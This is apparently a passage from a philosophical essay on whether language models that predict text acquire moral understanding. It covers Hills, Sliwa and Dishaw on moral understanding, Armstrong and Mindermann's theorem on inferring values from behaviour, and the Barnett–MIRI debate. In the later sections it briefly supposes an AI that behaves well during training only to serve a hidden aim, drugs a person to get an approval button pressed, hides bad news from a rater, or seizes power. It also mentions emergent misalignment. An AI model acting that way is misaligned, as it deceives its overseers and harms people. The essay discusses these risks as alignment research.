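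This gap matters much more for reflective values than for stated ones. Text can help a model predict what these writers would say after listening to a disobedient daughter, but only to the extent that people in similar positions have changed their minds and written about it.

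## Moral understanding

If people's moral verdicts follow a pattern, a model that predicts text well enough may find it. According to the argument from compression, the model then understands human values. An anthropologist who has spent years in a village understands its values in the sense that she knows why fathers there choose their daughters' husbands and can predict what the neighbours will say about a daughter who refuses. She need not think that the daughter has done anything wrong. Moral understanding, by contrast, is a grasp of why acts are right or wrong and of how moral considerations bear on what to do. Philosophers disagree about what this requires, and a system that only predicts text could meet some of their conditions much more easily than others.

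### Taking someone's word for it

A man who wonders whether to eat meat can ask a friend if animals feel pain and simply believe her answer. It seems odder for him to simply believe her answer about whether eating meat is wrong. Yet if she is reliable, he gains knowledge in both cases. In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) suggests that he would still lack moral understanding, which Hills defines as understanding why a moral claim is true.

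She spells this out as a set of abilities. Suppose eating meat is wrong because modern farming is cruel to animals. Someone who understands why it is wrong must believe that it is wrong and that the cruelty is the reason. In suitable circumstances, she must also be able to:

1. follow another person's explanation of why eating meat is wrong;
2. explain it in her own words;
3. conclude that eating meat is wrong, or probably wrong, from the facts about cruelty;
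4. draw the right conclusion about a similar case, such as wearing fur, from the facts about fur farms;
5. give the cruelty as the reason when she hears only that eating meat is wrong;
6. give the right reason in the similar case when she hears only the verdict.

The claim must also be true. If eating meat is not wrong, nobody understands why it is.

Sliwa (2017), in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, discusses an example that Hills used to show why testimony is not enough for moral understanding. Mary, who has thought hard about vegetarianism, tells Eleanor that eating meat is wrong because modern farming is cruel. Eleanor believes her, so she has true beliefs about both the verdict and the reason. But she would not know what to say about fish, or about animals that live in better conditions. More testimony might not help. Stephen Grimm, whom Sliwa quotes, points out that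 someone can accept every step of a mathematical proof on trust and still not see how the theorem follows. Hills thinks moral understanding is like practical know-how, which people acquire by practising.

Hills thinks understanding matters partly because it lets a person judge other cases correctly. It also matters for acting well. Kant compared two shopkeepers who give their customers the right change, one out of duty and the other out of self-interest. Hills imagines a third who gives the right change only because someone told him it was right. He may mean well, but he is not responding to the reasons that make it right. His action is right but not morally worthy, because morally worthy action means doing the right thing for the right reasons. A virtuous person is a "moral compass" who can usually find those reasons herself.

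This is an ideal, and Hills does not think everyone should always make up their own mind. She discusses Karen Jones's example of Peter, who is committed to opposing sexism but recognises only blatant cases. Peter should believe the women who tell him a man is sexist, even when he cannot see why.

### Knowing right from wrong

Sliwa thinks Mary differs from Eleanor only in knowing more. Mary can distinguish many ways in which farming might be cruel, such as crowding animals into filthy stalls or taking them from their young, and she knows which of these happen. Eleanor knows only that some such cruelty happens. After weeks of conversation with Mary, Eleanor might know enough to understand. How much is enough depends on the context, just as a drawer containing only air counts as empty in a bedroom but might not in a physics laboratory.

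This view is more favorable to language models, because a model's training text contains more testimony than any person has ever taken in. However, Sliwa adds that what people learn from testimony depends on what they already grasp. Someone who has never thought about disability and hears that a remark is "ableist" may learn only that it is open to some kind of moral criticism. A model has no concepts when its training begins, so it has to acquire them from text whose writers assume that readers already have them.

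Sliwa also thinks Hills asks for too much explaining. She describes Julie, who is honest and kind and does the right thing because she notices what matters in a situation. If someone asks Julie for her reasons, she may shrug and say that it's just the right thing to do. She can still help a friend who dreads meeting a quarrelsome relative at a family reunion. Julie asks who else will be there and how these quarrels usually go, which helps the friend notice things she had overlooked and work out what to do.

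For Sliwa, the capacity for moral understanding is therefore the ability to acquire moral knowledge, whether by perception, imagination, feeling, reasoning or testimony. Julie's case makes it hard to insist that moral understanding requires explanations, just as the grandmaster who cannot explain his judgement makes it hard to insist on them in chess. Sliwa also mentions philosophers with the opposite failing, who reason expertly about fairness but overlook the unfair treatment of women right in front of them. A language model is more likely to resemble those philosophers than Julie, because its training text is full of explanations.

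### From "it would be wrong" to "I shouldn't"

In *The Object of Moral Understanding*, Dishaw (2024) argues that someone can understand perfectly why an act is wrong without understanding how its wrongness bears on what to do. His example is a hedge fund manager who is thinking of buying the rights to a medicine that many people desperately need and raising its price. The manager knows that this would be wrong because he could never justify it to the people who could no longer afford the medicine. He can explain this and can also say whether slightly different schemes would be wrong, so he has every ability on Hills's list. But he thinks "So what?", decides that he should do whatever makes the most money, and raises the price.

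Dishaw argues that the ruthless manager's thinking is flawed, so not caring can't be his only failing. Dishaw compares him with a weak-willed manager who concludes that he should not raise the price, because it would be wrong, but does it anyway because he cannot resist the money. The weak-willed manager fails only in motivation, whereas the ruthless manager never reaches that conclusion at all.

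Another objection is that a man who sees no reason to avoid doing wrong does not really know what wrongness is, and so cannot understand why anything is wrong. Dishaw replies that people can explain a fact without fully grasping everything in it. If Zoe became an ophthalmologist because the job pays well and helps people, Alice can understand why Zoe did without knowing that ophthalmologists are doctors. Whichever side is right, the manager lacks some moral understanding that more explanations of why the scheme is wrong would not provide.

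A person can also weigh the right reasons and reach the wrong verdict. Dishaw describes Anna, a journalist about to travel to a conflict zone. If she tells her parents where she is going, they will lose sleep worrying, but to keep it from them she will have to lie. After careful thought, she decides that lying is right. Dishaw stipulates that she is mistaken. Anna cannot understand why lying is right, because it isn't, or why telling the truth is right, because she doesn't believe it is. Yet she has seen what matters on both sides. Her colleague Xavier is so excited about the trip that he never considers his parents' worry. He shows less understanding than Anna, even if he could explain why it is usually wrong to make people anxious.

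A defender of Hills could reply that Anna does understand why lying to her parents is to some extent wrong, though not why it is wrong overall. Dishaw responds with Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a student in occupied France who must choose between joining the Resistance and staying with his grieving mother. Suppose the student never judges either choice to be right or wrong to some extent, but feels pulled towards each in turn and then makes the wrong one. He still seems to understand a good deal about his situation, because he is moved by the considerations that should move him.

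Dishaw gives some conditions for this kind of understanding, though not a full definition. The person must be aware of a consideration, see it as important and tend to use it correctly in deciding what to do. For example, a woman thinking about going jogging on Sunday morning remembers that she promised to help a friend move house, and starts thinking instead about what to wear for carrying furniture. She understands how her promise bears on what to do, even if she has no idea why promises are binding.

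### Explanations and new cases

A language model seems to be in Eleanor's position, because everything it has learned about morality comes from what people have written. But training requires it to predict the reason that follows a verdict, or the verdict that follows a set of facts, across a vast number of arguments. This is more like practice than like taking someone's word, and it exercises several of the abilities on Hills's list. A model that could handle only the arguments in its training text, though, would be no better off than Eleanor.

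Hills's remaining conditions are harder for a base model to meet. A person who understands why eating meat is wrong also judges that it is wrong. The models in Simmons's experiment gave reasons for whichever side the prompt specified. If Andreas is right that the beliefs in a base model belong to the writers it represents, the model could have all six abilities without making any judgement of its own.

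Hills's standard also requires the judgement to be true. A model that had learned to condemn disobedient daughters as their neighbours do might explain the verdict fluently, but it would not understand why a daughter's refusal was wrong if the refusal was not wrong. Like the anthropologist, it would understand the neighbours' moral views.

### Treating wrongness as a reason

Dishaw's condition is a bigger problem for the argument from compression, because the hedge fund manager could be an excellent judge of other people. He might know that his sister would drop the scheme once she saw it was wrong, and that his main rival would go ahead. Knowing what other people treat as a reason is different from treating it as a reason oneself. Coming to share his sister's outlook would not necessarily make the manager better at predicting anyone's behaviour. Novels and court records contain both kinds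 of people, and a base model has to predict them all.

Dishaw's condition is about a step in reasoning, from "this would be wrong" to "I shouldn't do it". It doesn't require acting on that conclusion, since the weak-willed manager meets the condition and still acts badly. Whether a model acts on what it has learned is likewise a separate question from whether it understands. So it seems fair to apply the condition to a base model, even though the model has no medicines to sell and no decisions to make.

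A base model can produce that step when continuing the thoughts of a conscientious character and "So what?" when continuing those of a ruthless one. If moral understanding requires a settled tendency to take the step, a model does not gain that tendency by learning to predict both characters. Post-training might instill it, but then it would not come from compression.

Text is a better source for the kind of understanding that Anna has. A model can better predict what people will say about her dilemma if it represents her parents' worry as a reason against telling them and the lie as a reason against keeping quiet. It can do this even if it can't predict which verdict a particular writer will reach. A model that predicts a 70/30 split over a white lie may therefore have identified all the considerations that matter. But it has directly learned only which considerations people mention, and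 these will differ from the ones that matter wherever most writers overlook the same consideration.

### Feeling and experience

Sliwa argues that experience plays a large part in moral understanding. She quotes George Orwell's account of walking behind a prisoner to the gallows in Burma. The man stepped aside to avoid a puddle, and at that moment Orwell saw, without reasoning his way to it, how wrong it was to cut short a healthy life. Sliwa argues that such experiences show people in detail what makes an act wrong, and can help them recognise similar wrongs later. For example, a woman who has been the target of sexist remarks may notice a slight that other people miss.

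Some philosophers go further and hold that a being without consciousness, meaning subjective experience such as the way pain feels, could not understand morality at all. Semler (2025) argues against them in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*. One opponent, Raffaele Rodogno, imagines a blind woman with a device that identifies the colour of things she touches. He thinks she would miss part of what "red" means, because the links between colours and moods depend on how colours look, and that someone without moral emotions would likewise miss part of what "wrong" means. Semler replies that the blind woman still has the concept of red and can learn that blue makes people calm. Similarly, a being that had never felt pain could know that people in pain want it to stop, that pain changes how they behave and that causing it is bad. Semler adds that none of the abilities on Hills's list requires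 consciousness.

Carissa Véliz defends a more modest requirement, that a moral agent must have some sense of what pleasure and pain are but need not have felt every kind of pain. Semler doubts that such limited experience would contribute much to moral understanding. Someone who has known only ordinary sadness cannot understand depression just by extrapolating from it, and people who cannot imagine an octopus's suffering can still see that it is wrong to cause it. These examples are suggestive, but everyone in them has felt something. Semler accepts that the case for moral understanding without consciousness is partly speculative, since there are no existing examples of it.

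Even if consciousness is unnecessary, text may still not be enough. Semler relies on a philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that works exactly as a human does but has no experiences. A zombie would still pull its hand away from a hot stove, and it could tell from a child's face that she was about to cry. A base model trained only on text cannot touch stoves or see faces, whether or not it has experiences.

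### Being moved

Elisa Aaltola argues that moral agents have to share other people's feelings. Her evidence is that psychopaths are good at working out what others feel but do not share those feelings. Semler answers that psychopaths may understand morality but lack the motivation to follow it, or may have wider problems with governing their behaviour.

The suggestion that they understand but lack motivation works only if understanding does not itself include motivation. Dishaw reports that Laura Callahan and Nathan Howard have used cases like the ruthless manager's to argue that it does. He disagrees, since the weak-willed manager grasps everything he needs to and still gives in. Ordinary life supports Dishaw, since people often know exactly why they should apologise, and that they should do it today, but put it off anyway. Hills does not include motivation in her list of abilities either,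 though she thinks morally worthy action requires the right motives.

If Callahan and Howard were right that understanding morality involves being moved by it, compression could hardly provide moral understanding. Semler argues that even a being without consciousness could want others to be well off, because a desire is a state that combines with beliefs to produce action and need not feel like anything. But a base model is trained to make accurate predictions about people who have such desires, and it could do that without having them itself. The argument from compression therefore needs an account on which someone can understand morality without being moved by it.

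### What words carry

Much of moral life takes place in words. When a woman tells her brother why he ought to repay a loan, her argument is itself a piece of moral reasoning, and people also use words to make promises, apologise and accuse one another. An astronomer's notes, by contrast, only record a planet's orbit, which would be the same if no one described it. Text may therefore contain more of morality than of physics, since a model trained on these exchanges is trained on some moral activity itself as well as descriptions of it. This most strengthens the case for moral understanding on Hills's account, which defines understanding largely by the ability to give and follow reasons.

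Pock, Ye and Moore (2023) argue in *LLMs grasp morality in concept* that base models already grasp morality "in concept". They regard values as "social objects", which exist only because people have used them and argued over them for a long time. On their theory, the concept of fairness consists of its connections with other things, such as impartiality, and a model picks up these connections from text as a child does from the people around her. They argue that "disembodiment will do" for learning values, because values are shared, while bodily experience is particular to each person. In their view, post-training removes many of the moral outlooks in a base model and leaves those of its developers.

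Pock and colleagues describe an understanding closer to the anthropologist's than to Mary's. They say that no single coherent agent could understand all the contradictory things a society means by its values, and they count a model's lack of a coherent view as an advantage. Hills requires a person to judge that the act is wrong, and Dishaw requires her to give that fact the right weight. A model could grasp morality in concept without making that judgment or giving the fact the right weight.

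Pock and colleagues also argue that language is the best place to look for the truth about values, because people have done horrible things in the name of good and their written ideals are a better guide than their conduct. This is a reason to distrust conduct, but it does not show that the written record is complete. Pock and colleagues accept that models lose much of what cultures with strong oral traditions value.

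Even people who write a great deal may lack the words for what they know. Sliwa points out that before "stalking" came into common use in the early 1990s, a victim might have known very well how someone was wronging her but been unable to convey it fully. People like Julie, who act well and explain little, leave few reasons for a model to learn from. Orwell described the prisoner and the puddle so well that his essay can change the minds of readers who have never seen an execution, but its effect may depend on their having stepped round puddles themselves.

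### Moral sensitivity

In *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, Graff (2024) argues against moral understanding in machines. Moral sensitivity is the skill of noticing which features of a situation matter morally, and how. Like McDowell, Graff holds that no set of rules can capture this skill, and that learning it depends on a shared way of life, which Wittgenstein called a form of life. Graff traces this form of life to both biology and upbringing. When a mother corrects her son, she may ask how he would feel in the other child's place, and he learns from her tone how serious the matter is, whereas a neural network may get only the label "wrong".

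Graff imagines a care robot that learns from examples to stop a forgetful patient from buying food that contains gluten. The robot may instead have learned to stop him from buying anything that looks like bread, so when gluten-free bread reaches the shops, it interferes for no good reason. A language model is less likely to make this particular mistake, because people who write about such diets usually explain that gluten is the problem.

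Graff considers the objection that neural networks have already learned to use language, another skill that seems to resist rules. Graff replies that moral life differs in two ways. A moral situation includes sights, sounds and memories that the people involved share, so it is a less bounded input than a written conversation. Society also keeps changing, so new situations may be unlike anything in the training data.

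The point about inputs is the more serious one for language models. When a model reads about a case, someone has already chosen which details to mention, and much of moral sensitivity lies in that choice. If a nurse writes that a patient went quiet when his son came in, she has already noticed what matters. The model can still work out what the silence might mean and ask about things she left out, as Julie does with her friend, but it depends on other people to notice most of what it has to judge.

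Graff allows that a network might do the right thing as often as a good person does, but it is hard to know this in advance. When someone gives an excuse for breaking a promise, other people listen to his tone and consider whether he tried to call it off beforehand. These signs mean something to them because they share a form of life with him. They can judge a network only by its record, and a good record can mislead. Image classifiers that were highly accurate on ordinary pictures have mistaken a panda for a gibbon after changes that made no real difference to a human eye. Delphi's change of verdict when one more life was at stake looks like a moral version of the same failure.

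Graff adds that nobody can correct a network by asking it to imagine another person's point of view. People now routinely ask chatbots to do this and get sensible replies. However, a system trained on human writing has learned what people say when they understand a correction, so "I see what you mean" is weaker evidence of understanding from a chatbot than from a child. The evidence would be stronger if the correction also changed the chatbot's verdict on a different case where the same point applied.

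## Inferring what people value from what they say and do

The fourth premise requires both that people's moral verdicts follow a pattern and that this pattern is what people value. People act and speak from their values, but also from habit, confusion or a wish to look good, and a program that predicts what they say and do has to predict the combined effect. A theorem about inferring preferences from behaviour shows how hard it is to separate people's values from the other influences.

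### Three explanations of eating chocolate

Every evening Nora can have a chocolate bar or an apple, and she always eats the chocolate. Several explanations fit her choices. The most obvious is that she prefers chocolate and chooses what she prefers. She could also dislike chocolate and tend to choose whatever she likes least, or have no preference and eat chocolate out of habit.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split explanations of this kind into two parts. A reward function R gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1, for how much the person values it. A planner p turns those numbers into behaviour, and it includes her biases and mistakes as well as her good sense. The behaviour itself, a complete list of what she would do in each situation, is her policy, π. A planner and a reward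 function fit her if p(R) = π. For Nora's evenings, the three explanations look like this:

| Explanation | Value of chocolate | Value of apple | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| She likes chocolate | 1 | 0 | Takes the higher number |
| She dislikes chocolate | −1 | 0 | Takes the lower number |
| She has no preference | 0 | 0 | Takes chocolate whatever the numbers |

All three predict chocolate every evening, so watching her for another year would not help. Nor would it help if she were less regular. Suppose she eats chocolate on 90 evenings out of 100, and each planner follows its rule nine times in ten. All three then give chocolate a probability of 0.9, and each needs

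90 × log₂(1/0.9) + 10 × log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 47 bits

to encode the 100 evenings. Code length depends only on the predicted probabilities, so it cannot favour one explanation over another.

Offering Nora a biscuit or doubling the price of chocolate wouldn't settle which explanation is right, because each can be adjusted to fit whatever she does next. Armstrong and Mindermann allow for every such experiment by assuming that the observer already knows π and can predict Nora perfectly, which is the most any compressor could achieve. Every reward function still fits what she does, even one on which she values getting rained on most, because one can always pair it with a planner that ignores the rewards and outputs π.

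The choice of explanation matters to anyone who wants to help her. A friend who believed the first would buy her chocolate, while one who believed the second would hide it. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof by Tom Everitt and colleagues that a helper in this position has no safe option, because whatever it does, it falls short of the best result under some reward function by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

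### Why simplicity does not settle it

Scientists usually prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts, a rule known as Occam's razor. Description length is one way to apply it. Since the three explanations predict equally well, L(D|M) is the same for all of them and only L(M) can differ. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the length of an explanation by its Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it.

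1. Take any planner p and reward function R that fit Nora. Running p on R produces her policy, and "run the planner on the reward function" is a short instruction. So K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + a, where a is a small number of bits.
2. Given π, a short program can write out the explanation on which Nora has no preferences and simply does what π lists. So K(habit) ≤ K(π) + b, where b is also small.
3. Therefore K(habit) ≤ K(p, R) + a + b.

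This holds for every pair that fits, including the shortest, so the habit explanation is never much longer than the best explanation. The same steps work for the other two explanations, which extend those of the chocolate to Nora's whole life. One gives a value of 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else, and has her choose the option with the highest value. The other gives −1 to whatever she does and has her choose the lowest. Under the first, she always wants exactly what she does, so even walking into a glass door isn't a mistake.

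One might hope to throw out these peculiar explanations and keep a sensible one. But every sensible explanation has a double. Let −p be the planner that flips the sign of every number it receives and then does what p would do. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π,

so flipping both the planner and the reward function leaves the behaviour unchanged. Flipping them takes one short instruction, and so does flipping them back, which means the two explanations have almost the same length. If the true account is that Nora loves her children and sometimes goes about it clumsily, an account of nearly equal length is that she hates them and is hopeless at acting on it.

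Even if two explanations are nearly equal in length, the difference can matter, because on Solomonoff's weighting an explanation that is 10 bits shorter counts about 1,000 times as much. But which of the two is shorter can depend on the programming language. Engineers write the same problem either as maximising a reward or as minimising a cost, and in a language with a built-in instruction for minimising, the explanation with the perverse Nora might be shorter. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character. They exclude such tricks by requiring that the basic operations in the proof have short programs.

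### Is the sensible explanation longer?

The proof shows that the peculiar explanations are almost as short as the shortest one. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue for the conjecture that the sensible explanation, which matches how people judge each other, is much longer.

Suppose we describe Nora as someone who likes chocolate, wants to lose weight, and gives in when she is tired. We then have to state how strong each wish is and how tiredness affects her. Describing real biases takes a lot of such detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. If we treat this effect as a mistake, we have to include its size for each good. If we instead assume that people want whatever they do, we don't need these figures, because people then make no mistakes.

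An obvious objection is that the same reasoning would create a problem for physics, which explains events by laws and starting conditions. One could instead propose an empty universe and a single "law" that lists everything that ever happens, and by the same steps this would be nearly as short as the best theory. Few physicists would worry about that. The sensible account of Nora could even be the shortest of all if her mind really works as a contest between wishes and tiredness, because her lapses would then follow from the account and would not need to be listed.

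This is a good objection to the conjecture, but it does not help with the reversed explanation, which contains as much detail as the sensible one. Also, a physicist who only wants to predict events can accept an odd division between laws and starting conditions, but someone who wants to know what Nora values needs the division itself to be right. Excluding the three peculiar explanations by hand takes very little information, but slightly less peculiar ones would replace them, such as one in which Nora wants whatever she does except on Tuesdays. Excluding all of those too would more or less amount to writing the sensible explanation by hand.

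Training a language model rewards only accurate prediction, so it does not test whether the model can tell people's wishes from their mistakes. A model may well represent people as having wishes and making mistakes, because that is an efficient way to predict them. But a short code length does not show that the model has separated the two correctly.

### What people write about each other

So far the example has covered only Nora's eating. A defender of the argument from compression can say that text records much more than people's choices. Nora may write in her diary that she wishes she could stop. Her brother may tell a friend that she always gives in when she is tired. Novels and advice columns are full of such remarks, in which people say what they want and point out where others have acted against their own interests.

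The theorem also covers these remarks, because Nora's policy includes what she writes in her diary. Her remark that she wishes she could stop has several possible explanations: she may wish it, she may think a sensible person would, or she may write something similar every January. To treat the remark as evidence of what she wants, a reader has to make an assumption about the planner, namely that people's reports of their wishes are usually true.

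Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative. These assumptions concern what people are likely to want and what counts as acting more or less rationally. Observation alone cannot supply them because, as David Hume argued, no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. Yet people regularly attribute wishes and mistakes to one another and often agree about them. Since the theorem applies to people as much as to machines, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must already share some of these assumptions.

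Text is a good source for learning people's shared assumptions. A model can better predict what Nora's brother will write if it represents that people see eating until they feel sick as a lapse, and that they trust a resolution made after breakfast more than an excuse made at midnight. A good enough compressor of text should therefore learn the everyday theory people use to work out each other's values. But it learns this theory as a fact about how people talk. Whether Nora's resolutions really reflect her values better than her excuses do is a separate question, and more text only adds to what people say about it.

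Where people agree, this gap makes little practical difference. A model that applied the common assumptions to Nora would reach the same conclusion as her friends, and it would understand her about as well as an anthropologist understands the villagers she studies. Her friends have no better access to her reward function than the model does, but they hold the assumptions themselves, whereas a base model only has to represent that people hold them.

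The gap matters more where the assumptions differ. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite experiments in which people disagreed about the rational choice in a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of survey questions can change what people say they value. A model trained on all this disagreement has learned several theories of Nora, and someone has to choose among them to say what she values. American theories probably have disproportionate influence because so much of the text is American.

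Even with an agreed theory, it would be unclear what people's values are about. *The Pointers Problem* notes that people value things as they picture them, and that the picture may be wrong. Suppose Nora wants her grandmother's ghost to be at peace. She wants it to actually be at peace, not just to believe that it is. If there are no ghosts, no state of the world matches what she wants. Such cases may be common, since many people's values involve God, fate or the honour of their ancestors. A model can easily predict what Nora will say about the ghost, but it is much less clear what a correct statement of her values would be, or whether one is possible given her present beliefs.

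### Barnett's claim about GPT-4

AI safety researchers have long disputed a related matter, and much of the dispute concerns the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that expects advanced AI to be extremely dangerous. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky holds that human value is complex, meaning that no short formula such as "maximise happiness" captures it. In a parable he published in 2007, someone wishes for their mother to be further from the centre of a burning building, and the wish comes true when she is thrown out. The wisher had not mentioned wanting her alive and unhurt. Yudkowsky put the point in terms of description length, writing that all the judgements a person would make have a finite description, but "just because this complexity is finite does not make it small".

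A description of human values need not be unmanageably large. The human genome has about 3 billion letters at 2 bits each, or roughly 750 megabytes. If human values come from the genome, with upbringing and culture adding to them, a description of the inherited part should fit easily in a network with 7 billion weights, which takes up 14 gigabytes.

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, the researcher Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that recent progress had weakened MIRI's case and that GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that year, should make MIRI's researchers more optimistic. Readers have often mistaken this for the simpler claim that MIRI had expected AI to be unable to understand human values, a reading he warned against at the top of the post. He also did not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values.

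Barnett wrote about what MIRI called value identification. He took this to mean having a function that people can consult to find out how good an outcome is, about as accurately as an ordinary person could judge it. A system that merely understands values does not provide such a function, because it might lie about them or say nothing. GPT-4 gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and usually carried out instructions as people meant them. Barnett argued that MIRI had expected difficulty both in obtaining such a function and in getting an AI to pursue outcomes that the function rates highly, and that the first was proving easier than MIRI had thought.

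He supported this reading of MIRI with its own publications. Nate Soares, a MIRI researcher, wrote in 2016 that "safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be no easy task". In a talk a year later, he described the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called the scene fairly realistic as fictional depictions of AI go, but language models have not behaved much like the broom.

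However, GPT-4 had been through post-training, so Barnett's evidence is not purely about compression. Human raters tend to reward plain answers to questions. The knowledge behind the answers probably comes more from predicting text, since base models already represent several kinds of moral concern separately. But Barnett's claim requires both the knowledge and the willingness to share it, and compression explains at most the knowledge.

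### Knowing and caring

Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger replied to Barnett. Yudkowsky wrote that he had never expected a superintelligent AI to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He thought the complexity of human values mattered because engineers have no dependable way to give an AI a particular aim, and a complicated aim makes this harder and more dangerous than a simple one. He compared better prediction to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might need bearings but is impossible to build for other reasons.

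Bensinger expected knowledge to come more easily than concern because reality "bites back" when a system has false beliefs, but not when it has the wrong preferences. When a base model is trained, for example, a wrong prediction about what Nora's brother will write adds to the code length and training corrects it, but indifference to what becomes of him adds nothing as long as the predictions are right. People can also have the knowledge without the concern, like Dishaw's hedge fund manager, who can explain why his scheme is wrong but goes ahead with it.

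One commenter objected that developers can penalise bad preferences too, by rewarding good behaviour in a large share of the training examples. Bensinger replied that a system with an unrelated aim might come to believe that behaving well serves that aim, and training would then have no way to penalise it. As with Nora's chocolate, the same behaviour fits more than one set of wants. Later results have given some reason to worry about how training shapes a model's conduct. In emergent misalignment, for example, further training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated ones.

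Whether a model understands human values is a separate question from whether it cares about them, and the two sides disagreed less about understanding than their long exchange suggests. Soares recalled predicting, in a conversation around the end of 2021, that ethical questions would be no harder for language models than other questions. Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected models to handle language so well so early. So MIRI's researchers, who were among the most pessimistic about AI, did not dispute that a good enough predictor would learn what people say they value.

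### A short pointer to a complicated thing

Another reply to the complexity of value uses description length. Writing down what people value from scratch might take hundreds of millions of bits. But if a language model already contains that description, a programmer can refer to it in a line or two, for example by having a second system query the model about which outcomes are good. In symbols, L(V), the number of bits needed to state the values V, may be enormous, while L(V|M), the number needed given the model M, is tiny. A participant in the discussion put the argument roughly this way, and Barnett accepted it as a reasonable summary of his side.

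The saving is real, but a critic replied that a program that dials a random telephone number to ask a stranger what is good would also be short. Others found the comparison unfair because a stranger knows nothing about the situation and takes a long time to think, whereas a model inside the system could have all the relevant information and answer at once. They were right that the model would be a much better adviser, but the example still shows that the length of a pointer doesn't indicate the quality of what it points to.

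A more serious difficulty is that a good model gives every aim a short description, including "what people value", "what people say they value" and "what people will applaud". A programmer who writes the instruction herself need not choose the shortest description. But training may select whichever simple aim fits the examples, and the result then depends on how long the right aim's description is compared with those of the wrong ones. A better model shortens all of these descriptions, and there is no reason to expect it to shorten the right one most.

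*The Pointers Problem* gives an example of an aim that is close to the right one but still terrible. An AI shows someone pictures of mass graves, and she gives them a low rating. The AI might learn that she wants there to be no mass graves, or that she wants nobody to tell her about them. Yudkowsky raised a related worry. Any function that people hope to connect to an AI has to exist somewhere in the physical world, and if it consists of a person pressing a button, a powerful system could drug the person to get the button pressed.

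This exchange is useful for the argument from compression because it separates having a description of people's values from being able to identify it. A model that predicts people well may contain a good description of what they value alongside several similar but incorrect ones. People will often say the same things whichever description is correct, so prediction gives limited help in choosing between them.

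### Ordinary judgement and reflection

Part of the disagreement came from different uses of the phrase "human values". Barnett meant stated values, or roughly what people will tell you if you ask them. MIRI's researchers often meant something closer to reflective values. Yudkowsky calls his version coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer.

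Soares argued that answering ethical questions as well as an ordinary person is not enough. In his example, Alice is in labour and the car taking her to hospital has a flat tyre. Knowing to call an ambulance is easy compared with identifying aims that would still be good if an extremely powerful system pursued them as far as it could. He did not think anyone could infer such aims from people's answers to dilemmas. He strongly expected that a system pushing the world towards whatever GPT-4 classes as moral would produce a bad future.

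Barnett thought this set the standard too high. He pointed out that Yudkowsky had said he was not asking for perfect values, or even for good arguments about dilemmas on which reasonable people disagree, and would settle for an AI that did not kill everyone. Ordinary judgement is good enough to rule out killing everyone. Barnett also noted that the parable of the burning building is about wishes that any ordinary person has. He seems to be right on both points about stated values, but they don't answer Soares's doubt about reflective values.

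Soares suggested a test in which a model is trained only on text from before 1990 and asked what superintelligent machines should do. He did not expect the next generation of models to propose that the machines work out what people would want after careful reflection. He admitted that this would test the relevant ability only indirectly. A model could think of the idea and still be wrong about where people's reflection would lead, and he warned that small errors in its picture of how people reflect could lead to very different conclusions. In the first orbit experiment, too, a model made almost perfect predictions but got the law of force wrong.

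By early 2025, when members of the forum LessWrong voted on the best posts of 2023, Barnett had restated his view more simply. He wrote that many people around 2015 had imagined an AI that would follow a slightly wrong goal to its logical extreme, but that language models usually do what their users mean. Seth Herd, who reviewed the post, called it extremely important but thought the discussion had made essentially no progress. Another reviewer argued that the whole field had changed its mind. In 2007, this reviewer said, getting even an approximate statement of human values in a convenient form had seemed impossible without first building a superintelligence, but GPT-4 had shown that it was possible.

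Later in 2025, the essay *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* examined how closely an AI's motives must match people's. Image classifiers make mistakes that no person would make, but people can still rely on them for many purposes, even with pictures unlike those in their training data. The essay suggests that an AI with alien motives might be reliable in the same way. It is more optimistic about this than Yudkowsky and Soares are, but it describes relying on such motives to stop an AI smarter than people from seizing power as extremely dangerous. The comparison also applies to knowledge of values. A model's concept of cruelty could differ from a person's in strange cases but agree with it in nearly every case that comes up, which would be enough for most purposes, though not for Soares's.

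Research from 2026 partly supports Barnett's claim. Zhu and Lazar had models write checklists that covered most of what experts looked for in a moral analysis, which is probably more than an average person would manage. But Zewail and colleagues found that GPT models misjudged the moral concerns of people outside the West. They found these errors by comparing the models' estimates with people's own answers, a check that nobody can run on what those people would value after long reflection.

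## Behavioural tests of moral grasp

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether a nurse may look up her neighbour's medical file out of curiosity. The chatbot replies that she may not, because patients are entitled to privacy. That is a good answer, but it doesn't show whether the chatbot picked out what matters in the case or produced a sentence that usually follows questions about nurses and files.

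Haas and colleagues name the facsimile problem in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Nature, February 2026). *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) describes it as the worry that a model may imitate the surface form of moral reasoning without any stable commitments underneath. Haas and colleagues therefore distinguish moral performance, producing morally acceptable outputs, from moral competence, producing them on the basis of the morally relevant considerations. Their co-author Joshua May, a philosopher, told his university's news site, UAB Reporter (2026), that "you can perform well but not understand". He does not think existing systems have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might.

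Language models already do well on behavioural tests of moral grasp, though a good imitation of moral understanding would do just as well. In *A moral Turing test*, a set of experiments from Google DeepMind, people read justifications for various choices and guessed whether a person or a language model had written each one. They did better than chance but were right less than 75% of the time. They had no overall preference for the human justifications, and in especially hard moral cases they preferred the models'.

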